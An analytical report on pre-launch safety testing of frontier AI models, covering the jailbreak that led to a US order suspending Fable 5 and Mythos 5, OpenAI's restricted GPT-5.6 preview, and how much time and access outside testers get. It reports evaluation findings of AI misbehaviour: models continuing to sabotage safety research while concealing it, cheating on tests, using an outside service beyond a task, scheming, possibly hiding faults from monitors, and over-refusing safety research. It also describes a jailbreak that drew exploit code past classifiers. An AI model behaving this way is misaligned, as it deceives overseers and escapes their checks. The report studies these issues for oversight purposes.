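
### Testing before the launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version of the same model, had classifiers meant to block access to the model's most dangerous hacking skills.

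Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that, before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged the safeguards substantially more effective than those of any model already in use. The statement doesn't give the hours for each tester or say that any of them prompted a change.

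Anthropic expected narrower jailbreaks and designed the classifiers to limit the damage. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them gives an attacker only help that is probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The larger margin led to more refusals of legitimate requests, and many users complained.

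The later dispute was largely about whether Amazon's researchers had broken into this margin or reached the dangerous abilities behind it.

### From Amazon's report to the order

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

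Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, Thursday 11 June. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding. The agency said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, as *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reported. Officials then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

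Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It imposed export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

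Amodei called the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night after realising that the order would effectively take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), which also reported that he had acted at President Trump's direction.

Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law because Lutnick applied it to the mere use of a model. Fable 5 had not failed any published standard. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes Shakeel Hashim's objection that the order was not based on a formal testing process or agreed thresholds for danger.

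It is unclear whether CAISI's experts had any part in the order. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and a US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the issue clearly needed attention. But press accounts of the NSA's review don't establish that CAISI advised Lutnick. CAISI's known work on the jailbreak is its testing of Fable 5's old and new safeguards, which Anthropic reported when the controls ended.

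### Was Anthropic reckless?

The administration complained about Anthropic's conduct as well as the jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Amodei had refused and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026).

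A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that the company had ever refused to fix an issue. These accounts are partly compatible, since Amodei could have been willing to fix the model but not to withdraw it before seeing the evidence. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

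Another official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). That is true, but it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was reckless. Anthropic had warned publicly at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and UK AISI has found them in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. If so, officials had either accepted this risk or thought it was smaller.

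The charge would be stronger if the jailbreak gave the public the full abilities of Mythos 5. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that did this. Anthropic disagreed and tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report:

- **Finding the vulnerabilities.** Many less capable models could find the same ones. These included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model.
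- **Showing how to exploit the one flaw.** Every model Anthropic tested could do this. It names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

Dozens of security practitioners supported Anthropic, calling the export controls misguided and saying the reported jailbreaks did not show unique hacking abilities, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Axios also reported on an open letter in which experts told the administration that other leading models had the same problem.

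Anthropic's comparison is a good answer to the evidence in Amazon's report. If attackers can get the same results from a model they can download, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop them from getting those results. The comparison is less convincing about what else the technique could do, because Amazon's researchers may have used easy examples just to show that the bypass worked.

A better test would apply the technique to hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 performed almost as well as Mythos 5, the officials would be right about the danger. If it still failed, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor would be much more convincing. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it gives results only for the flaws in Amazon's report.

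### A possible second motive

The jailbreak doesn't fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That version had fewer safeguards by design, so its users had less need for a jailbreak. Anthropic controlled the risk mainly by choosing who could use it.

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House also acted because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, but it would explain why the government restricted foreign nationals' access to both models.

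The order in which the models returned also fits a concern about who was using them. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the less protected version, for a set of American organisations. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were roughly 100, including federal agencies. Fable 5 remained offline for several more days. If the government had worried only about weak safeguards, it would probably have restored Fable 5 first.

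### What Anthropic changed

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic, working closely with the government, trained to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

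Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording.

With a 99% block rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once if the attempts were independent, though Anthropic might ban the account long before then. The 99% figure is good evidence that the classifier recognises Amazon's method, but it doesn't measure how hard Fable 5 is to jailbreak in general.

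The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no rate, so outsiders can't weigh the classifier's benefit against this drawback. This matters particularly for software flaws, because a programmer trying to fix one often has to ask much the same question as an attacker trying to exploit it.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic's summary gives no scores. If the summary is accurate, CAISI thought well even of the safeguards that the government had found inadequate on 12 June. However, such a broad verdict doesn't show how much the new classifier improved the safeguards.

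Apart from its timing, this case meets the standards for a credited change fairly well. Anthropic attributes the classifier to a named outside finding and describes what it blocks, and CAISI, an outside body, tested the result. But Amazon found the problem, and Anthropic says only that Amazon helped review the report and evidence, not that Amazon's researchers tried the technique again. CAISI's test is therefore useful independent evidence, but not strictly a retest.

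Something other than the classifier may have persuaded the government. In his announcement, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls.

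Anthropic also promised that when a future model substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get earlier access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic will assign technical staff to work with them and provide computing power for their research. It will also notify the government of serious jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. Sharing those safeguards could make retests more common, though Anthropic doesn't commit to publishing the results.

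Finally, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

1. **Capability gain:** how much more an attacker can do than with other available tools.
2. **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
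4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes this finding look minor, but the criteria are sensible, and an agreed scale would have let both sides argue about something more specific than whether a jailbreak existed.

### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

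OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before releasing it. The company expected it might have to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June, and news of the restrictions came out the next day (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)).

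The request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Quartz (2026) reported that the government wanted to test the security of new models before companies released them widely. The published reason did not involve a particular flaw in the model.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which companies were taking part, whereas Axios reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI objected in the same post that the arrangement kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits because it thought they were the quickest way to a wider release.

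OpenAI also gave its own reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release, writing that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use GPT-5.6 or combine it with other tools. It might therefore have limited the launch even without the government's request, though probably less strictly.

During the preview, CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would launch publicly that Thursday. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying that companies decided for themselves when to release models and needed no permission.

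The official was right about the law, since the June executive order on AI created no licensing requirement. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government used export controls to take a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to think that refusing could hurt the company.

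### What changed between the two system cards

OpenAI published one system card with the preview and another with the general release 13 days later, on 9 July. Readers can compare the two cards to see what OpenAI reported differently.

| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Later card, 9 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's rating for hacking ability | High | High |
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general release |
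| Monitoring catches dangerous cyber activity, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Monitoring catches dangerous cyber prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Monitoring catches dangerous cyber answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Monitoring catches dangerous biology activity, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Outside tests of the model | SecureBio, Irregular, METR and Apollo | The same four and UK AISI |
| Outside attacks on the safeguards | Mentioned only in general terms | Described for UK AISI and four unnamed organisations |

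The monitoring scores don't show a clear improvement. The system caught slightly more of the dangerous cyber prompts but slightly fewer of the dangerous answers, and its overall score fell by one percentage point. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases, so these differences may be noise. None of the biology scores changed.

OpenAI claims only in the July card that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, block about ten times as much as those for earlier models. This comparison doesn't show that the safeguards became ten times stricter during the two-week preview. OpenAI might have tightened them during that time, or it might have just calculated the figure later.

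The tenfold increase probably came from OpenAI blocking a wider range of activity or adding protection in other layers, which would also explain its warning that the safeguards could inconvenience legitimate users. Better detection by the monitor that makes the final decision can't be the main cause, because OpenAI describes that monitor's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's. The July card, unlike the preview card, mentions an option to retry a prompt on a less capable model, much like Fable 5's switch to Opus 4.8.

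OpenAI also tightened its rules for vetted security researchers, who can use more of the model's hacking skills. In July it required individual researchers in this programme to turn on stronger account security, and said it was taking more steps to restrict access in high-risk countries and by high-risk organisations. Neither measure appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Both would suit a government worried about foreign access, but OpenAI doesn't attribute them to the government or to a tester.

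OpenAI narrowed one claim about hacking between the preview card and the July version. In its section on cyber safety training, the preview card says that models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the July version, the comparison is with reliably carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. The new wording allows for successful attacks on weaker targets, which UK AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out in some circumstances. The change may only be stylistic, since OpenAI doesn't connect it to UK AISI and kept the broader wording in the card's introduction.

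### New outside results in the July card

Most of the new material comes from UK AISI's results. Besides its simulated network attack and jailbreaks, the institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol on expert-level hacking tasks. The model scored 95%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5, but the margins of error were about 10 and 12 percentage points, so the gain is uncertain.

The institute also found no confirmed cases of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging AI safety research in ordinary research tasks. When placed partway through tasks in which sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it about 1% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage privately but did not tell the user.

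The model tried to cheat in 12% of UK AISI's hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. During one impossible task, it used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute. UK AISI also found that monitors detected the model's hidden misbehaviour much more reliably when they could read its reasoning as well as its actions.

These findings are useful to anyone who has to supervise the model, but OpenAI doesn't report changing GPT-5.6 because of them. It did work to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI and the private organisations reported.

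The government's intervention doesn't account for all of these repairs. The private organisations received access on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and OpenAI doesn't date UK AISI's rounds. The longer July card therefore includes work that began before the White House made its request. Some repairs were also complete by then. Both cards report that OpenAI's best automated attack initially succeeded in 10% of cases, and that its success rate fell to 0% after more work on the safeguards.

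CAISI's tests were the main government testing during the preview, but they left even less public evidence. The July card has no section on them, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found a flaw, asked for a change or only confirmed what OpenAI already knew.

### Testing or government pressure?

The two interventions mixed outside findings with government pressure. The table gives the most likely contribution of each.

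| Change | Contribution of outside testing | Contribution of government pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's finding triggered it | The order forced it |
| New classifier for Fable 5 | Amazon's finding determined its target | Probably the reason Anthropic built it so quickly |
| Anthropic's promises of earlier access | Little | Probably the main reason |
| Restricted preview of GPT-5.6 | No finding cited | The White House requested it |
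| Repairs to GPT-5.6's jailbreaks | UK AISI and private testers found the flaws | May have allowed more time |
| Stricter cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 | None credited | Possible, but OpenAI calls them a precaution |

Anthropic might not have built the new classifier without the order. The company considered the behaviour in Amazon's report routine defensive work that other models could also do, so it had little reason to inconvenience programmers by blocking it. Amazon's finding gave Anthropic something specific to fix, but government pressure probably made the fix worth the inconvenience.

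OpenAI would probably have repaired at least some of the flaws in GPT-5.6 without government pressure, though the additional time may have helped. It had been fixing jailbreaks found by UK AISI since 2025, before the US government held back any model, and was already working with private testers in early June.

The severity of the jailbreaks alone makes it hard to explain why the government treated the two companies differently. Fable 5 went offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. GPT-5.6 went on general release even though UK AISI, which had inside information, had found universal jailbreaks and expected to find more. It is unclear whether US officials knew of these results.

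Still, under a consistent rule based on jailbreaks, officials would have treated GPT-5.6 at least as strictly as Fable 5. Their trust in each company, their suspicions about Chinese access and OpenAI's willingness to limit its launch may have mattered more than the test results. The interventions are therefore weak evidence that a worse finding leads to a stronger response.

### Did the changes last?

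Anthropic loosened its interventions on 1 September 2026, two months after Fable 5 returned. The company had said on 30 June that it would refine its new classifier to block fewer legitimate requests, so it had already planned some loosening.

Anthropic could loosen the classifier without undoing the repair by training it to recognise ordinary debugging more accurately while still blocking Amazon's technique. But it could also reduce complaints by accepting a greater risk, and users would mainly notice fewer refusals either way. Once the government withdrew its controls, Anthropic had less immediate pressure to keep the safeguards strict, while programmers still had reason to complain about them.

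OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-5.6. It called its July safeguards a conservative starting point and promised to reduce their effect on legitimate users while keeping them hard to defeat.

The original 99% figure describes the safeguards at the end of June, so it can't show how well they worked after 1 September. To find out, a tester would need to try Amazon's technique, some variations on it and a fixed set of ordinary coding requests on the versions from before and after the change. If more of the ordinary requests got through after the change, Anthropic had improved the classifier, unless more of the attacks did too, in which case it had given up some of the protection it added in June.

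## Did testers have the time and access to change anything?

Outside testers had about two extra weeks with GPT-5.6 because OpenAI limited the model's first release at the government's request. Most models launch without such a pause. When companies or testers have disclosed the length of outside testing, it was usually one or two weeks, which leaves little time to fix what testers find. Their findings also depend on how much of the system the company lets them see.

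### How long testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one called the change reckless.

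Many of the published testing periods in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection by the blogger miclchen. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

| Model | Launch | Outside testers | Reported period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI's outside experts | About 6 months |
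| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or 3 weeks by METR's count |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 1 week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
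| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Four private organisations | More than a month |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

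The table supports the Financial Times' contrast between GPT-4 and later models, but it doesn't show a steady decline in testing time. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and ten business days with Opus 5.5 two years later. Many companies never disclose how long outside testers had, so the typical period could be longer or shorter than these.

A week of access also gives testers less than a week to test, because they have to connect their tools to the model and check that low scores reflect its abilities and not a technical fault. Anthropic said UK AISI's work on Sonnet 4.5 involved "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround".

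Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues conclude in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that testers with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing tests and basic attacks, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. This can make a model look safer than it is. Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 is an example of this limit.

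### From first access to launch

Little time can remain between testing and a model's release. UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, and Anthropic released it 11 days later, on 24 November.

| Step | Days |
| --- | --- |
| From the start of testing to launch | 11 |
| Testing, 13 to 20 November | 8 |
| Left to report, fix and retest | 3 |

Those three days were a Friday and a weekend. Earlier that year, Anthropic had estimated that adjusting a classifier would often take one to ten days. Even a one-day fix would have left the institute only two days to write its report and test the repaired system. Retraining the model and testing it again was not realistic in that time.

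This calculation assumes that UK AISI reported everything at the end. If it had reported a flaw after the first day, Anthropic would have had ten days, enough for a week to fix the flaw and three days of retesting, the time the institute later spent on Opus 4.6. Prompt reporting can therefore matter as much as a longer test, at least for flaws that testers find early.

UK AISI found that Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with AI safety research, a problem that retraining could reduce. The improvement came ten weeks later, with Opus 4.6. The short schedule may explain the delay, though Anthropic might also have decided that the problem was not serious enough to postpone a launch.

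METR had a similar schedule for two OpenAI models. It finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, three days before the launch. It received the first snapshot of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and gave preliminary findings on 14 November. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the report as published on 19 November. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, no longer than most of these periods, but it finished two weeks before OpenAI published the system card, so OpenAI had more time to respond.

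### Testing one version and releasing another

Starting tests earlier gives testers more time but a less finished model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release. If it does, a reassuring result may no longer hold, and the company can dismiss an alarming one as out of date.

Claude Opus 4 is the best-documented case because Apollo tested both the early snapshot and the released model. The released model schemed less than the snapshot when testers did not strongly press it to pursue its goal, but no less when they did. Relying on the snapshot's results would therefore have overstated the released model's danger without that pressure, but retraining had not solved the problem.

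Most differences between versions never get such a check. METR received an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5 a week before the release. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early snapshots and the final candidates of o3, but it says METR's results came from the early snapshots. The released o3 may therefore have a different cheating rate from the roughly 1% that METR detected.

Models can also change after release. In the same system card, OpenAI compares o3 with the latest version of o1 and notes that o1's scores may differ slightly from those published at its launch. So an outsider who repeats a test months after a release may get a different result even if the original test was sound.

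One remedy is to give testers the final version, but then they usually have to start late. Another is to let them start on a snapshot and then confirm their main results on the final version, as UK AISI did for Opus 4.6. This takes less time than a full second test and would at least reveal a large change between the two versions.

Testers who have the right version of a model may still not get a useful measurement. METR (2026) tested the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating.

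| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR had the correct model, so the uncertainty came from the tasks and the model's behaviour. More time might have let METR redesign the tasks to make cheating harder.

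### What deeper access adds

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let the government institutes see much more than an ordinary user can. A user whose request fails may not know whether the model refused it or a classifier blocked it, or how close it came to succeeding. The table combines the lists in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's post from the same day. OpenAI's list covers only its work with UK AISI.

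| Access | Company | How it helps a tester |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful-only models | Both | Shows what the model can do and how harmful a jailbroken answer is |
| Prototypes of safeguards | Both | Reveals faults before customers depend on the safeguard |
| Versions with some protections off | Both | Lets the tester study one layer at a time |
| Internal policies and design details | Both | Directs the tester to the likeliest weak points |
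| Classifier scores | Anthropic | Shows whether a failed attack came closer than the last one |
| Reasoning of the safety monitor | OpenAI | Shows why the monitor blocked or missed something |

Classifier scores are particularly useful when time is short. A tester who can see only whether a request was blocked has little way to tell one failed attempt from another. With scores, the tester can see which changes helped and keep them. Records from monitoring the model's reasoning can similarly show a tester which mistake to investigate.

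Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels:

- **Black-box:** The tester sends requests and reads the answers. The tester may also have a helpful-only version, see the model's reasoning or turn classifiers off.
- **Grey-box:** The tester gets limited access to the model's inner workings or the classifiers' responses, and may train the model further on chosen data.
- **White-box:** The tester can examine and change the model's internal states in full, and can control further training more closely.

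On this scale, most of the access the institutes received was still black-box. The classifier scores were grey-box, but neither company reports letting the institutes retrain a model or examine its internal states. The institutes could therefore study the safeguards closely but learn much less about the model itself.

This suited jailbreak testing well, but it is less suited to finding abilities or aims that don't appear in a model's answers. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which methods with access to a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that ordinary prompting missed. Retraining a model can also bring out abilities that would otherwise stay hidden.

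Companies have reasons to limit such access. A tester could leak a successful attack or use a helpful-only model to cause harm, and someone with enough information about a model's internals might reconstruct parts of it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting each tester's permissions and recording what testers do. Company staff already have to set up and supervise the work, and these measures would take more of their time.

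Deeper access also makes a jailbreak harder to interpret, because real attackers would not have UK AISI's advantages. This is a fair reason not to treat the institute's success rate as an attacker's, but a weaker reason to delay a fix, because attackers can work on a released model for much longer than a tester can before launch.

Even this level of access is not enough for some questions. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning and use a version with fewer restrictions. It saw some open misbehaviour and took it as a good sign that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them from the company's monitoring. METR writes that a traditional pre-launch test can't rule this out, because a tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

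### Does continuing work find more than a single test?

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that ongoing work with outside testers is more valuable than one-off tests before launch. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI about once a week from May to August 2025, and Anthropic kept in daily contact with the institutes during critical periods. OpenAI also built special versions of its system to follow up on UK AISI's results.

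The best support for their claim is CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT Agent, which relied on software flaws that at first seemed unexploitable. A tester with only a few days might well have given up on them. UK AISI's work with OpenAI was also ongoing, so it tested each fix to OpenAI's biological safeguards in its next round.

These cases don't separate the effect of continuing work from the effect of better access. The institutes also had more time in total and were attacking new safeguards, which probably had more flaws to find. Neither company says how many hours were worked or compares the results with a single test on similar terms.

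Single tests have also found serious flaws, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability to a publicly known jailbreak technique. Finding simple flaws like this doesn't take months of cooperation, so the companies' claim is more plausible for complex attacks.

A fair comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same access and the same number of hours. One team would do all its work in the week before launch, and the other would spread its hours over several months, with repairs in between. Until someone does this, the evidence that ongoing testing improves repairs is stronger than the evidence that it finds more flaws per hour.

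Ongoing testing also has a disadvantage. OpenAI says it deliberately did not tie UK AISI's work to an individual launch, so the company had no natural point at which to stop and require a satisfactory result. OpenAI released GPT-5 while still patching a jailbreak the institute had found. Having testers work throughout the year and also check the final version before each launch would avoid this problem.

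METR now assesses broader risks as well as testing individual models. It did these broader assessments in February and March 2026 and again from August to October. The second round included *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had extensive inside access for this work, which was not tied to a launch. The published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed, so METR's greater access did not give the public a comparable amount of evidence.

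### When the White House limited UK AISI's access

UK AISI lost early access to some American models in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, without giving it to the institute for testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time the institute had been left out of testing before an Anthropic release. Similar American organisations got access.

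On 24 September, Politico reported a likely reason: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, covers tests by the institute. The official's statement fits those cases only if American testers went first.

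Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reported that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to UK AISI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outsiders that did test it before release.

METR (2026) had access for ten business days. If it finished testing before launch day, it must have received the model by about 8 September, so UK AISI's exclusion was probably not because the model was unfinished. METR focused on whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess the model's alignment, so its work could not replace UK AISI's tests for sabotage or attacks on safeguards.

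Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5, and temporarily set its cyber safeguards to block more borderline requests. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg on the White House request, and press accounts don't show whether UK AISI received GPT-6 Sol or Luna before their release.

The administration reversed its request in October. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) also relies on the Telegraph, so it is not separate confirmation. The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to, and neither article establishes that the institute has received a new model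 since.

Requiring American tests first could make UK AISI's work less useful, even if it eventually gets every model. CAISI had one week with Opus 4.5, and UK AISI started its tests 11 days before the launch. If UK AISI had waited a week for CAISI to finish, it would have had four days. Testing in parallel or delaying the launch would avoid this loss, but a company is unlikely to want a delay.

The public would also lose evidence. UK AISI's findings appear in several system cards, whereas CAISI has stopped publishing its research. If CAISI found the same flaw and reported it privately, the company might still fix it, but outsiders would be less likely to learn that testing had led to the fix.

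### Should there be a fixed waiting period?

The most developed proposal is a minimum time for testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate" for most kinds of risk and testing method. AEF-1, a proposed standard for outside evaluations, says testers often need the same period for substantially new systems, as miclchen notes. The American executive order of June 2026 instead sets a maximum of 30 days for government access.

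UK AISI had seven business days between the start of its tests on Opus 4.5 and the launch. With 20 business days, testing would have started on 27 October. If it had still taken eight calendar days, Anthropic would have had 20 calendar days to respond instead of three. That is enough for many classifier repairs and a retest, though perhaps not for retraining the model.

Testers would probably use some of the extra time for better tests. If testing took all 20 business days (28 calendar days), repairing a classifier took ten days and retesting took another eight, the whole process would last 46 days. A rule meant to produce repairs would therefore have to reserve time after testing ends, in addition to setting a minimum testing period.

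Charnock and colleagues identify several drawbacks of longer testing. Company staff have to support the testers, the launch may be late, and the model may change so much that the results no longer apply. The last problem is manageable if testers can briefly check the final version. A late launch is a harder problem, especially if competitors don't have to wait, so companies would have more reason to accept a rule that applied to all of them.

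A single fixed period would also suit some releases badly, since four weeks may be too long for a small update and too short for a model with unfamiliar abilities. Charnock and colleagues suggest limited access for minor updates and the deepest access for models with a large jump in capability. This is more sensible than treating every release alike, but someone would have to decide how to classify each model, and a developer in a hurry would have an incentive to call its new model a minor update.

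A waiting period for public releases would not cover a company's own use of the model. Staff can use a new model for months before customers get it, and METR's concerns about hidden misbehaviour apply during that time too. Earlier outside testing would help, as would a separate wait before internal use, like the 14-day one Anthropic is trying for AI research.

Finally, a company could wait the full period and still launch the model unchanged. Testers would have more time to find a flaw, but the company could ignore it unless the rule also required a response. The gpt-oss review suggests a modest requirement that would not give testers a veto. Before launch, the company could publish how many recommendations it received, which it adopted and why it rejected the others.

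## Can an outsider check what a developer says it fixed?

An outsider can often confirm that a tester found a fault, but rarely that the developer's repair worked. The developer chooses what to publish about the repair. The tester has usually agreed to keep some of what it saw confidential, and may have to let the developer read its report before publication. Often, nobody outside the company tests the repaired system.

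### Four sentences on GPT-5.5

OpenAI's four-sentence account of how UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking is more candid than most such passages, so it shows roughly how much a careful reader can learn from a system card. The hacking safeguards had the same layers as OpenAI's biological safeguards.

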